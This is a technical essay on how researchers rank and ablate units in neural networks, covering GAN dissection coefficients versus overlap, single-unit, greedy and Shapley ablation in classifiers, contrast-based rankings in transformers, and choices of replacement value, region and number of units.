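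To get the gradient, the program must trace a coefficient's effect through the remaining layers of the generator, the pixels, and the segmentation model. The optimisation therefore needs the segmentation model's graded score for each pixel, such as a 70% probability of tree, rather than a yes-or-no mask. A tiny change in a coefficient usually leaves every pixel's label the same, so the gradient through a mask would be zero almost everywhere.

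Finally, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 largest coefficients and set the other 492 to zero. They use 20 for every concept and generator to make the results comparable.

The cut to 20 units determines more of the selection than one might expect. Bau and colleagues say they added the penalty to get a minimal set of units, but an L2 penalty tends to spread the coefficients over more units. Suppose two units' coefficients only need to add up to 1. The penalty is 0.71λ if each unit gets 0.5 and λ if one unit gets the whole 1, so the optimisation will split the total between them. If 40 units each contributed a fortieth of every tree, all 40 would get the same coefficient. The choice of 20 among them would be arbitrary, and ablating those 20 would remove half of each tree.

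### Two units that can stand in for each other

A toy case shows what the joint search can achieve and why the starting point matters. Units A and B can each draw a certain object without the other, so it vanishes only if both are off. Unit C is active wherever the object appears, but the later layers ignore it. With partial ablation, let the presence of the object be

presence = 1 − α_A × α_B.

Ablating only A (α_A = 1, α_B = 0) leaves the presence at 1, and so does ablating only B. The presence falls to 0 only when both coefficients are 1.

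Suppose units C, A and B have IoUs of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.06 with the object. If we rank them by overlap and ablate the top two, C and A, the object stays unchanged.

Now leave insertion aside for a moment and optimise removal. The amount removed is α_A × α_B, so its slope is α_B for unit A, α_A for unit B and zero for unit C. If all coefficients start at zero, all three slopes are zero as well, and the optimisation never gets going. Starting from the normalised IoUs, with a λ of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the coefficients develop like this:

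| Unit | IoU | Start | After 1 step | After 7 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.12 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | close to 0 |

A higher coefficient for A makes the slope steeper for B, and vice versa, so the two coefficients raise each other. B's coefficient would rise even with no overlap, because its slope depends on A's coefficient and not on its own. This is an advantage over any ranking that scores units one at a time.

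Only the penalty lowers C's coefficient, which takes about another hundred steps to reach 0.5. If the optimisation had stopped early, C would still outrank any useful unit whose coefficient had settled at, say, 0.8. How much of the original overlap ranking survives in the final one therefore depends on the length of the optimisation and the size of the penalty.

With insertion, switching on either A or B is enough to draw the object where it is absent, so the presence after partial insertion is 1 − (1 − α_A)(1 − α_B). When both coefficients start at zero, this has a slope of 1 in each, so optimising the full objective would find this pair even without the IoU start. By contrast, if two units can only draw the object together, ablating either one removes it, so the removal part of the objective has a useful slope at zero and the insertion part has none. This seems a good reason to include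 both interventions, even for someone who only wants to remove objects.

The toy case also suggests that the method might struggle when many units can each draw the object alone. If there are five such units and their coefficients all start at 0.5, the slope of the removal part is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, for each of them. With twenty units it is 0.5¹⁹, or about two millionths, so the penalty would outweigh it and the coefficients would fall. Real units are unlikely to be perfect substitutes for each other, but an object drawn by many partial substitutes should still be harder for the optimisation than one drawn by few.

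### Coefficients and overlap compared on church trees

Bau and colleagues compared the two rankings on trees in the church generator. They ablated larger and larger sets of units from the top of each list and plotted the causal effect on the trees. Units chosen by coefficient had the stronger effect. In the example pictures, the trees shrink as the set of ablated units grows. A set of Chinese reading notes on the paper, *GAN DISSECTION ICLR19 精读* (2020), also summarizes the plot as showing that ACE works better than IoU.

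It is not surprising that ranking units by their coefficients did better, since the coefficients were optimised to maximise the effect of intervening on trees and the plot scores both lists by that effect. The size of the gap is more informative, but one plot for one concept in one generator is weak evidence of how large the gap usually is.

The coefficients start from the IoUs, so the plot doesn't cleanly compare correlation with causation either. A unit with a high IoU starts with a high coefficient and keeps it unless the optimisation lowers it. If the two lists share many units, overlap may be a good guide to cause, or the optimisation may simply not have moved far from its starting point. Repeating the search from several random starting points would help distinguish these explanations, because units that ranked near the top every time would owe their place to the interventions.

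The segmentation model also complicates the comparison. The optimisation lowers the amount of tree that this model detects, which it can do by removing the trees or by changing them just enough that the model no longer detects them. Overlap rankings are less exposed to this problem because they aren't adjusted using the model's output on altered pictures. The effect is probably modest here, because the optimisation adjusts only 512 numbers, the same numbers have to work for every picture, and the example pictures do show fewer trees. But it could account for some of the gap between the two curves, and measuring the removal with a different segmentation model would be an easy way to check.

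Another weakness is that the objective also counts insertion. The optimisation draws half its positions from places with the object and half from places where it could be inserted, so removal and insertion carry about equal weight. A unit can therefore have a high coefficient because it adds trees, even if it does little to remove them.

A unit may even get a high coefficient without being a tree unit. A unit's insertion constant is its average value at trees, which could well be close to zero for a unit that helps to draw sky. "Inserting" that unit into a patch of sky would mean switching it off, which might make it easier for a tree to appear there. Ablating it where a tree already stands would do almost nothing, because it is nearly off already. If such a unit ranked in the top 20, it would take up a place in a removal experiment without contributing to the removal. Bau and colleagues'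 objective would allow this, but it may not happen in the church generator. Someone interested only in removal could drop the insertion term, but would lose its help with interchangeable units.

The optimisation changes one of the layer's 64 positions at a time, whereas Bau and colleagues' final removal experiments ablate the units over the whole map. When only one position changes, the tree units next to it stay active, and later layers combine neighbouring positions. A unit that matters mainly for a tree's overall shape may therefore seem less important in the optimisation than it is in the removal experiments.

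The coefficients give an ordering of units that should work well together, but they don't measure each unit's individual effect. In the toy case, A has a coefficient of 1 because B's coefficient is high, yet ablating A alone removes nothing. A unit with a coefficient of 0.9 also doesn't remove one and a half times as much as a unit with 0.6, and the same unit could get a different coefficient with another penalty. Shapley values, which average a unit's contribution over many sets, come closer to measuring each unit's own share of the effect.

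The ranking by coefficient is only approximate when just the top 20 units are ablated, because the optimisation tuned the coefficients with all 512 units included. Suppose units A and B can each draw the object without the other, and they rank 20th and 21st. Ablating A but not B is pointless, because B still draws the object. A unit ranked 25th would have been a better choice if ablating it had an effect without B. A second round of optimisation restricted to 20 units would catch this, as would trying a few swaps between units ranked just above and below the cutoff.

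### The return to overlap in 2020

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues returned to ranking units by IoU. They used it to choose the units whose ablation removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, the 20 units for adding doors, and the 20 units for each concept in the painting tool. They also dropped the insertion constant. To add a door, they force each unit to its own top-1% threshold, which is the same for every concept.

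The 53.3% figure can't be used as the result for IoU ranking in the 2018 comparison, because the two papers use different threshold rules, which may produce different lists of "best overlapping" tree units.

On their project page, Bau and colleagues describe the 2020 paper as updating the methods and unifying the analysis with that of classifiers. They did not abandon the coefficients altogether. Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), collects this line of work and still includes a section on measuring causal relationships by intervention and an appendix on computing causal units.

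The main text of the 2020 paper doesn't explain the change, but there are good practical reasons for it. A single run over a thousand pictures gives the IoU of every unit with every concept the segmentation model can label. The model used in 2018 could label 336 object classes, so ranking one layer's units by coefficient for all of them would take 336 separate optimisations. Each optimisation step requires generating altered pictures and computing gradients through two networks. Finding positions where a door could go takes still more pictures, because the only way to find them is to try adding a door.

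IoU also works with any source of masks. Optimising the coefficients requires a segmentation model that supplies gradients, which rules out outlines drawn by people, who would have to redraw them after every step. IoU has only a threshold to tune, whereas the optimisation has a penalty, a step size, an insertion constant and a stopping rule.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether units that correlate with trees also cause them. Ranking units by IoU and then ablating them is a fair test, because the ranking doesn't use interventions and so the trees might have stayed. If they had ranked by coefficient, a drop in tree pixels would mainly have confirmed that the optimisation worked. It would still have shown that some small set of units controls trees, but not that one can find this set by measuring overlap.

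The coefficients make more sense when the aim is to remove as much as possible with a fixed number of units, or to find out how much any 20 units can remove. Ablating the top 20 units by IoU left 46.7% of the tree pixels in place. The remaining trees could depend on units outside the top 20, or it could be that no set of 20 would have done much better. An overlap ranking cannot distinguish between the two. If an optimised set of 20 removed 80% on new pictures, that would show that a better choice of units exists. If it also removed only about 53%, that would suggest that trees depend on more than 20 units, but the evidence would be weaker because the optimisation can fail to find the best set.

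## Ranking units in classifiers by the damage their removal does

Researchers can rank a classifier's units by how much accuracy each class loses when they are removed. This ranking is based on interventions from the start, but it applies to a class such as "ski resort" rather than a visual concept such as snow. Someone who wants to remove snow would have to pick classes that depend on it and look for units whose removal lowers accuracy on all of them.

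### One unit at a time

Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier, which has 365 classes. They ablated one unit, recorded the accuracy on each class, restored the unit and moved on to the next. This produced a table with a row for each unit and a column for each class. Sorting the "ski resort" column ranks the units for ski resorts, and the other columns can be sorted the same way without further ablations.

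Accuracy here means balanced accuracy at telling one class from the other 364. For ski resorts, this is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. A network that never answered "ski resort" would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, but its plain accuracy would be about 99.7%, which is why plain accuracy would be useless here. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means that it recognises about 7%.

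Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on held-out ones. Most units have little effect on any one class, so their measured effects are partly chance, and some top-ranked units will look important only on the training images. Measuring the damage on those same images would therefore overstate it.

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all classes |
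|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Ski resorts are a typical case. When Bau and colleagues removed the top 20 units for each of the 365 classes in turn, balanced accuracy on the class fell to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. So about 4% of the layer's units provide nearly all of the layer's contribution to a given class.

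Ski resorts can account for less than half of the 0.7-point drop in accuracy over all classes. Even if the network had gone from recognising every ski resort to recognising none, the average over 365 classes would have fallen by only 0.27 points. Other classes must have lost the remaining 0.4 points or more, which is equivalent to reducing about three classes of average accuracy to zero. The classes affected were presumably other scenes with snow, mountains or trees.

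Removing the least important units can even raise accuracy on ski resorts, perhaps because some of them are evidence for competing classes. Bau and colleagues also found that units ranked among the four most important for many classes match visual concepts better than units ranked that high for one class or none. This makes sense if the network reuses a snow detector for every class that snow helps identify.

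Adversarial attacks provided a partly independent check on the ranking. Such an attack changes an image imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies it, for example labeling a ski resort as a bedroom. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose peak activation changed most were those that the ablations had ranked as most important to the original class and the target class. The attack algorithm does not use the ranking, so the agreement is decent evidence that the ranking captures how the network normally classifies images.

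### The dispute over class selectivity

It would be convenient if one could tell which units matter from their responses alone, without ablating anything. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this for class selectivity, which they defined as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on the other classes has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit scores 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

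Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the damage to the network's overall performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may be misleading, and that such units might even harm performance.

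They measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as beds or trees, and said it was unclear whether the results would carry over to features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage appears when accuracy is measured separately for each class. For example, removing a unit that responds to beds from the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. Removing any one unit in the layer lowered overall accuracy by at most one point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

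Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ablating selective units does less damage to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. A unit that matters to only one class out of 365 can't change the average much, however heavily that class depends on it. Damage to single classes is more relevant to removing a concept, so I agree with Zhou and colleagues about measuring it.

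Zhou and colleagues tested how well a unit's responses predict which class its removal will damage most. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies of AlexNet and tested it on the units of two others. The classifier predicted the worst-hit class correctly for 38.1% of units when given each unit's selectivity for every class, and for 38.7% when given its IoU with every concept. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. Overlap scores therefore contain a lot of information about causal importance in a classifier, but predictions based on them alone are still wrong for most units.

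A large drop in accuracy on one class could be noise, because with 200 test images for each of 365 classes, at least one class will do noticeably worse by chance after almost any change. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, as in *Network Dissection*, and ablated the new directions one at a time, measuring the drop on the worst-hit class with the same images. The real units produced larger drops than the random directions in both AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet18, so noise alone does not explain them.

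The result also depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout on the fifth layer, which switches off a random half of the layer's units at each training step. The largest class drop shrank for all units, and far fewer units matched a concept. Some of the class-specific information apparently moved to the fourth layer, where the drops grew. Dropout trains a network to work without any particular unit, so removing one afterwards should be expected to do less harm.

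Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to relying on ablation at all. Ablation measures the effect of removing a unit that was present throughout training, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units. They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the average selectivity of all units. Penalising selectivity in a ResNet18 lowered its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network for CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 while losing about two percentage points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

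A network could reduce this penalty and stay just as selective by moving its selectivity from individual units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations and found that these had also become less selective, so the penalty seems to have reduced selectivity generally.

Their experiments show that a classifier can perform well without very selective units, but not that an ordinary classifier makes no use of the ones it has. The bed unit is good evidence that it does use them, which is what matters when removing beds from an existing network. But a network trained to avoid selectivity might well not rely on a small set of units for any class, and every ranking in this section would then work poorly.

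### Greedy ablation

A weakness of ranking units by the damage from removing each one alone is that two interchangeable units both score zero, because either can replace the other. Leavitt and Morcos point to a study by Amjad and colleagues whose results this may have affected. In that study, ablating single units suggested that selectivity was unimportant, but ablating more and more units together suggested that it was beneficial.

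Greedy ablation partly corrects for this by measuring the remaining units again after each removal, but it can still miss a pair of units if damage appears only when both are removed. When Zhou and colleagues removed five units chosen this way, accuracy on a class fell by about 28 points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40 points, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

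### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, score each unit by its effect in many different partial networks. Let *V*(*S*) be the network's performance when only the units in the set *S* are working. The Shapley value of unit *i* in a network of *n* units is

φ*ᵢ* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)] / (number of sets of the same size as *S*),

where the sum runs over all sets *S* of the other *n* − 1 units. Equivalently, one can imagine switching the units on in a random order and crediting each with the improvement at its turn. The Shapley value is the average credit over all orders.

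For two interchangeable units, either of which raises performance from 0 to 1, there are two orders:

| Order | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Ablating either unit alone would give both a score of zero. The Shapley values also add up to the difference in performance between the whole network and one with every unit off. Ghorbani and Zou prove that no other scoring rule does this and meets three other conditions. These are that units with no effect on performance in any set get zero, units that are interchangeable in every set get equal scores, and scores for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the separate scores.

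Shapley values divide credit fairly, but ranking units by them doesn't always identify the set whose removal does the most damage. Two units that only work together get half the credit each, as do two interchangeable units, but removing one unit is enough to disable the first pair, while disabling the second requires removing both. Suppose either A or B is enough to provide 10 points of accuracy, and C provides 6 points on its own. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 6. Removing the two top-ranked units, C and either A or B, lowers accuracy by 6 points, whereas removing A and B would lower it by 10. With twenty interchangeable units, each would get only a twentieth of the credit and might rank below units that matter much less.

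Computing the values exactly is impossible for a large network, because the number of sets doubles with every unit. Ghorbani and Zou estimate them by sampling:

1. Put all the units in a random order and remove them one by one, replacing each unit's output with its mean over a set of images.
2. Credit each unit with the drop in performance at its turn.
3. Stop when performance falls below a floor, and count the remaining units' contributions as zero. In Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 units, removing about 10% at random is enough to ruin the network, so this saves most of the work.
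4. Repeat with new orders, but measure only the units that might still belong on either side of the cut-off for the top 100. This "multi-armed bandit" rule avoids spending time on units whose place is already clear.

In a test on a smaller network, the bandit rule needed only 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling and produced an almost identical ranking. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) also combines random orders with a bandit rule.

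Removing the 10 units with the highest values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 left it at chance level. Removing 20 random units did not change the accuracy. Many of the top 100 units are in early layers and respond to general properties such as colour or texture, so this experiment breaks the classifier without removing any particular concept.

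For single classes, Ghorbani and Zou measured performance by the share of that class's images the network recognised, and excluded the 20% of units that contributed most to overall accuracy. For the class "carousel", the network recognised 20% of images after the top 10 units by Shapley value were removed, and 8% after the top 20 were. With a gradient-based ranking called neuron conductance, the figures were 64% and 40%. There were only 25 test images per class, so 8% is two images and 40% is ten, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously. Ranking by Shapley value also beat ranking by single-unit ablation on the four classes shown, which suggests that interactions between units matter in practice.

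### Category contrasts and circuits in transformers

In a vision transformer, a unit is usually one coordinate of the vectors inside a layer, with one value per image patch. Several recent studies rank such units with a method from brain imaging. They show the model pictures from two categories and sort the units by how differently each one responds to the two. The method needs no outlines or ablations, but like class selectivity, it measures only correlation. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) applies the idea to image generators by contrasting two text conditions.

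In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) studied Topo-Omni, a model for images, sound and text that they had trained so that neighbouring units respond alike. They compared units' responses to faces and objects, then suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images. Face identification fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the units selective for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected face identification.

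AlKhamissi and colleagues computed each unit's mean activation on faces minus its mean on the other categories, and subtracted a multiple of this difference from the unit's activation instead of setting it to zero. If a unit averages 5 on faces and 2 on everything else, subtracting 3 turns a typical face response into a typical response to something else. This removes the face signal but keeps the unit's other variation, so it may well disrupt other functions less than zeroing the same units would. The comparison with other regions shows that the effect is specific to faces, but it changes both the units and the direction in which their activations are shifted. Shifting random units along their own difference between faces and other categories would help to separate the effects of these two changes.

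Ten per cent is also a large share of the units to suppress. In language models, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the top 0.5% of units, ranked by contrast, lowered performance by 5.3%, against 1.0% for random units. Ablating 5% of the units lowered it by 15.2% and 12.7% respectively, so most of the damage no longer depended on the ranking. Image models may behave differently, but the comparison shows why ablating small groups is a better test of a ranking. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds the lowest-ranked units as a second comparison group and repeats the random selection 15 times for each model.

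Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, rank units by the damage their removal does to other units. They start from the units that are unusually active on a given image, zero one of them, and look for units in the next layer whose activation falls sharply. They keep the ones that also share many of their most activating images with the first unit, and repeat this layer by layer. The resulting group, or circuit, is meant to represent one concept in the image, such as "flags" or "blue scales".

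Across three transformers, zeroing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%, whereas zeroing equally many random units lowered it to 72.8%. Accuracy fell by 18 points in a standard vision transformer and by 45 in a Swin transformer. Part of the gap between circuits and random units may arise because Kwon and colleagues start from units that are highly active on the image, while many random units will already be close to zero, so zeroing them changes little. Random units with similar activation would be a harder test. The experiment also measures only whether the model still classifies the image correctly, so it doesn't show that a circuit for flags affects flags in particular.

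The small unit counts from Inception-v3 don't hold for every newer model. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) masked units in InstructBLIP, a model that describes images in words. Making it fail on an object required masking between 8% and 26% of the units in its vision encoder, which for dogs meant 20,000 units. In the small module that connects the encoder to the language model, masking 70 units was enough for dogs. A better ranking might have reduced the number needed in the encoder, but the difference within one model suggests that the choice of component matters at least as much as the ranking.

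### What each ranking costs

| Ranking | Work required |
|---|---|
| Category contrast | One run of the network per image |
| Gradient estimate | One forward and one backward run per image and class |
| Single-unit ablation | One partial run per image and unit |
| Greedy ablation of 10 units | About ten times as much as single-unit ablation |
| Neuron Shapley | 21 hours on 100 machines for Inception-v3 |

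Ablating single units in a late layer takes little compute, because a researcher can store the layer's activations once and rerun only the layers after it. In VGG-16, those are three fully connected layers. Ranking 512 units on 36,500 images takes about 19 million of these partial runs and covers all 365 classes. In an early layer, nearly the whole network has to run again for each ablation. Greedy ablation repeats the measurement after every removal and needs a separate sequence of removals for each class. Each sequence uses only that class's images, so ten removals take about ten times as much compute in total as the single-unit ranking.

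The Neuron Shapley figure is for one performance measure over all 17,216 units, on machines with 12 processor cores each. Ranking the units for another class requires a new run, although Ghorbani and Zou used far fewer images for single classes.

Gradients can approximate the effect of ablating a single unit with little compute. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses this approximation to pick the 50 most important units per class in the last block of a vision transformer. It multiplies the slope of the class score with respect to a unit by the distance between the unit's activation and its mean. If the activation is 6, the mean is 1 and the slope is 0.3, replacing the activation with its mean should change the score by about 1.5. One backward pass gives this estimate for every unit. But the estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the activation and the mean, and an interchangeable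 unit can again score zero because the slope is zero while its substitute is active.

More computation doesn't make up for having too few test images. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) found that removing single weights from large networks changes accuracy by little more than noise, so the resulting ranking is less reliable for a ResNet than for a small network. Removing whole units has larger effects, but with 25 images of a class, a unit whose removal lowers accuracy on that class by two percentage points will often appear to have no effect. Ranking units by the drop in the class score instead of the number of errors would get more information from the same images, since the score can fall well before the predicted class changes.

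## Choosing the replacement value, the region and the number of units

A ranking gives the order in which to ablate units. The researcher still has to choose the value that replaces a unit's activation, the positions in the feature map where it is replaced, and the number of units to ablate.

### The replacement value

Four replacement values are common:

- **Zero ablation** sets the unit to 0 for every image. It assumes that 0 is roughly the unit's value when the concept is absent.
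- **Mean ablation** sets the unit to its average over many images. It assumes that the average is neutral, which is doubtful for a unit that is always either 0 or 10 and never 5.
- **Resample ablation** copies the unit's value from another image, picked at random. The unit really does take such values, but the other image may contain a tree.
- **Optimal ablation** sets the unit to whichever constant disturbs the network's output least on average. It assumes that the researcher can specify which output to preserve.

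Bau and colleagues use zero, while Ghorbani and Zou use the mean. Li and Janson proposed the fourth option in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, which distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. The replacement deletes the unit's information about the current input, and it may also "spoof" the later layers by feeding them false information or a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the network relied on the unit.

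Slides from the course CS221M contain a tiny network in which setting a unit to zero causes spoofing. The network returns the larger of two numbers, *x* and *y*. It first computes A = *x* − *y* and B = *y* − *x*, replacing negative results with 0. It then computes *y* − 100A and *x* − 100B, again replaces negative results with 0, and adds the two. For *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, A is 0 and B is 2, so the output is 5 + 0 = 5. If we zero B, the output becomes 5 + 3 = 8, which is larger than either input. In this network, B = 0 normally means that *y* is not the larger number, so zeroing B gives the next layer false information about the inputs.

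Zero can be just as misleading for a unit whose values are always far from it. Suppose a unit in a generator has a value of 12 at trees and 9.5 elsewhere, and trees cover 20% of positions, so its mean is 10. A unit in the next layer subtracts 9.5 from this value:

| Replacement | Result at trees | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0 |
| Zero | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Mean (10) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
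| Resampled value | 2.5 or 0 | 2.5 or 0 |
| Mean over tree-free positions (9.5) | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation gives the next layer an input that does not occur even in pictures without trees. This might remove the trees, but it might also remove much else. Replacing the units' values with their mean over all positions is much less disruptive, but it leaves a faint tree signal everywhere. Using the mean over only the positions without trees removes the signal cleanly.

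If a unit has a value of 6 at trees and 0 elsewhere, zero is the right replacement value. The ordinary mean, 1.2, is a poor choice because it leaves a fifth of the signal at the trees and adds 1.2 to the sky. It therefore makes sense to check the unit's values where the concept is absent before choosing a replacement.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a language model, using sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. They attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do.

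The choice of replacement value also affected which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that from counterfactual ablation, which replaces each component's value with its value on a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, saw a similar difference when they deleted the parts of GPT-2-small that it did not need for predicting acronyms. They could shrink the model by about 20% with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed, and by 33% with mean ablation while keeping 100% accuracy.

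However, broad conclusions can stay the same when the replacement value changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed groups of components in five language models on six tasks. Ablating the attention heads and larger blocks that mattered for one task damaged performance on other tasks about as much as on that task, while ablating individual neurons had more task-specific effects. These conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

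These studies mainly concern language models, so their percentages may not apply to image networks. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total, and that output need not be near zero when it is uninformative. Many units in an image classifier do output zero when inactive, so zero ablation is probably less disruptive there.

Optimal ablation would also need a different objective to remove objects. Li and Janson choose the constant that keeps the model's output closest to the original. In a church generator, this objective would favour constants that keep the trees. One could instead compare only the parts of the picture without trees, but with a constant chosen that way, the generator might still draw trees where they were before.

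### What zero does in a Progressive GAN

VGG-16 uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, so an ablated unit has the same value as an inactive one. The Progressive GAN generators use leaky ReLU, which only shrinks negative values, so an inactive unit can have a value below zero. Zeroing a tree unit with a negative value raises it, which could shift the output at a treeless position very slightly towards a tree.

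The older bedroom GAN that Bau and colleagues examined was a baseline that Karras and colleagues trained with ordinary ReLU and batch normalisation.

Zeroing units in a Progressive GAN also changes the other units, because of pixelwise normalisation. At each position, the network divides all 512 values by the square root of their mean square. In a copy of the dissection code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, this division comes at the start of the next layer, after any ablation. If the ablated units account for a share *s* of the sum of squares at a position, the division makes the remaining values larger than they would have been by a factor of

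1 / √(1 − *s*).

For 20 units of typical size, *s* is 20/512, or 3.9%, and the other units grow by 2%. If the 20 units are three times the typical size, as tree units might be in the middle of a tree, *s* is 35% and the others grow by 24%.

Ablating tree units therefore amplifies the other units where the tree units were most active. This may help the generator fill in the wall behind a tree, but it may also distort the picture. It also complicates the comparison with random units, which will usually be less active there and so cause less amplification when ablated. Random units with similar activations would be a fairer control.

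### The region

A researcher can remove a concept, such as trees, from every picture by ablating its units over the whole feature map. Ablating the same units only at the positions that correspond to one tree erases that tree and leaves the others.

GANpaint changes units only in the part of a generated picture that the user brushes over. The user first picks a concept. In the 2020 version by Bau and colleagues, drawing activates the concept's 20 units under the brush, and erasing sets them to zero there. The later layers then compute the pixels, including the edges and whatever appears behind an erased object. Users can combine several edits in one picture.

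The brush can't be more precise than the layer's grid. A tree 60 pixels wide and 90 pixels tall would touch between 6 and 12 of the fourth layer's 32-pixel cells, depending on where it falls on the grid. The fifth layer's cells are about 16 by 16 pixels, which allows finer edits if its units match the concept equally well.

Later layers combine neighbouring cells, so active tree units just outside the brushed area may partly restore the tree. Extending the area by one cell on each side should help, but could damage a second tree nearby.

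Activating units to draw an object works only in some places. Bau and colleagues activated 20 door units at every position in 10,000 church pictures. They could easily add doors to buildings, especially over an existing window, but hardly ever to trees or sky. In 2018, Bau and colleagues had traced the same kind of edit through the later layers. Its effect grew until the twelfth layer and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They did not know how the later layers suppress doors in unsuitable places.

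A painted edit affects only one picture, while ablating the whole map for every random input affects everything the generator produces. Neither changes the weights. In a blog post, Bau (2020) contrasts GANpaint with a later method that does edit the weights, for example so that a generator produces horses wearing hats.

Ideally, units should be ranked by ablating the same kind of region as in the final ablation, but the coefficient search intervenes on one position at a time. A copy of the optimisation script on Hugging Face has an option that leaves out insertion and measures the object over the whole picture, but the search still ablates only one position per picture. Someone who wants to remove a concept everywhere would have to change the script so that the search ablates the whole map.

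### The number of units

A removal curve shows how much of a concept remains as the set of ablated units grows. The researcher ablates the top unit and measures the concept's remaining area, then ablates the top two together, then the top three, and so on. The church generator's curve for trees starts at 100% of the tree area and falls to a little under 50% at 20 units.

The region also affects the curve. In the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues measure ablations over the whole map. A script for removal curves on Hugging Face instead ablates the units in one cell at a time, for each cell that contains part of the object, and measures what remains of the object there. By default, it repeats this for every number of units up to 30, so a picture with trees in 20 cells requires 600 altered versions. Because the units stay active in neighbouring cells, this curve will probably show less removal than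 one for the whole map.

Ablating the first few units often produces much of the effect. In the ski resort experiment on VGG-16, ablating the top four units lowered balanced accuracy by about 4.4 points per unit, and ablating the next 16 lowered it by about 0.7 points per unit. Part of this decline in effect is unavoidable, because accuracy was approaching chance.

The curve can flatten even when some of the remaining units matter. If two units are interchangeable, the curve drops only after both are ablated, so stopping at the first unit that makes no difference would miss their effect.

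Bau and colleagues use a fixed set of 20 units, or 3.9% of the layer. This is sensible for comparisons, but there is no reason to think 20 is the best number for any particular object. Slides by Bau (2020) instead show the effect of zeroing 30 units in a generator's fifth layer that draw watermarks.

For removing one concept, a better stopping point depends on how much each further group of units removes and how much else it damages. Here is an invented example, with collateral damage measured as the share of non-tree pixels that change noticeably:

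| Units ablated | Tree area left | Collateral damage | Extra trees removed per extra point of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 1% | 25 |
| 10 | 60% | 2% | 15 |
| 20 | 45% | 4% | 7.5 |
| 40 | 35% | 9% | 2 |
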